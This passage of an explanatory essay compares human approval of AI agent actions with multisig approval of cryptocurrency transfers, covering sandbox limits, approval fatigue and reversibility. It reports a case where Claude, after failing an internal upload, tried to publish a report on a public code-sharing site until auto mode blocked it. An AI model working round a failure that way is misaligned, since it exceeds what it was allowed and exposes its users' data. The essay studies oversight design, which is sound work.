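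Greig also reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorisations. A company that gives agents permission to spend should therefore know in advance how to cancel every permission at once. The published accounts don't say exactly what the AI tool did, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

### Where the comparison with wallets fails

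The invoice is an easy case because a payment has a fixed set of fields, which many of an agent's actions lack. Software can decode an Ethereum call if it has the contract's ABI, but a shell command can download and run a script that may later change. A user can read every word of an agent's email before approving it, but no decoder can show how the recipient will understand it.

An AI agent's actions are also harder to preview than blockchain transactions, because software can copy a public ledger but not most of what an agent acts on. Developers can try a command on a copy of a project's files, but they can't copy a supplier's accounts department or another company's private database. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer, as safe, but notes that tasks needing the network or the host computer break the isolation. A command that looks harmless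 in a sandbox may therefore do something else once it can reach the internet.

A blockchain network checks every signature before it runs a transaction, but a computer's shell normally runs whatever command it receives, so the agent's developer has to add a check. AP2 adds one for purchases, but most other actions have no equivalent.

Agents also ask for approval far more often. Bybit's executives approved a transfer every two or three weeks and could reasonably have spent 20 minutes on each one. Anthropic says that developers who use permission prompts can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 20 minutes each, 100 decisions would take more than 33 hours. Even at 30 seconds each, they would take 50 minutes, and the experiment suggests that people would catch fewer dangerous commands as the day went on. Advice that suits the owners of a large multisig, such as rebuilding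 every request on a second computer, is therefore impractical for most of what agents do.

An agent may also try another way to do something after a refusal or an error. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A user who approves each step separately may not notice that several harmless-looking steps lead to something they would have refused. This is a good reason to let users approve plans as well as actions, with limits that apply to the whole task.

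AI agents are in one respect easier to supervise than cryptocurrency wallets, because some of their actions can be undone. A confirmed blockchain transfer is usually irreversible, but a developer can undo a bad edit to a file if the project keeps earlier versions. Asking in advance about every edit wastes attention that the user needs for actions they can't undo, such as publishing a password, deleting the only copy of a database or sending $4,800 to a stranger. Payments vary in how easily they can be reversed. A cardholder can often dispute a charge, and AP2 keeps signed mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, but recovering money after a bank transfer may be much harder.

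For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Its own experiment suggests that such reviews work poorly after dozens of routine prompts, so they should be rare enough for people to take each one seriously.
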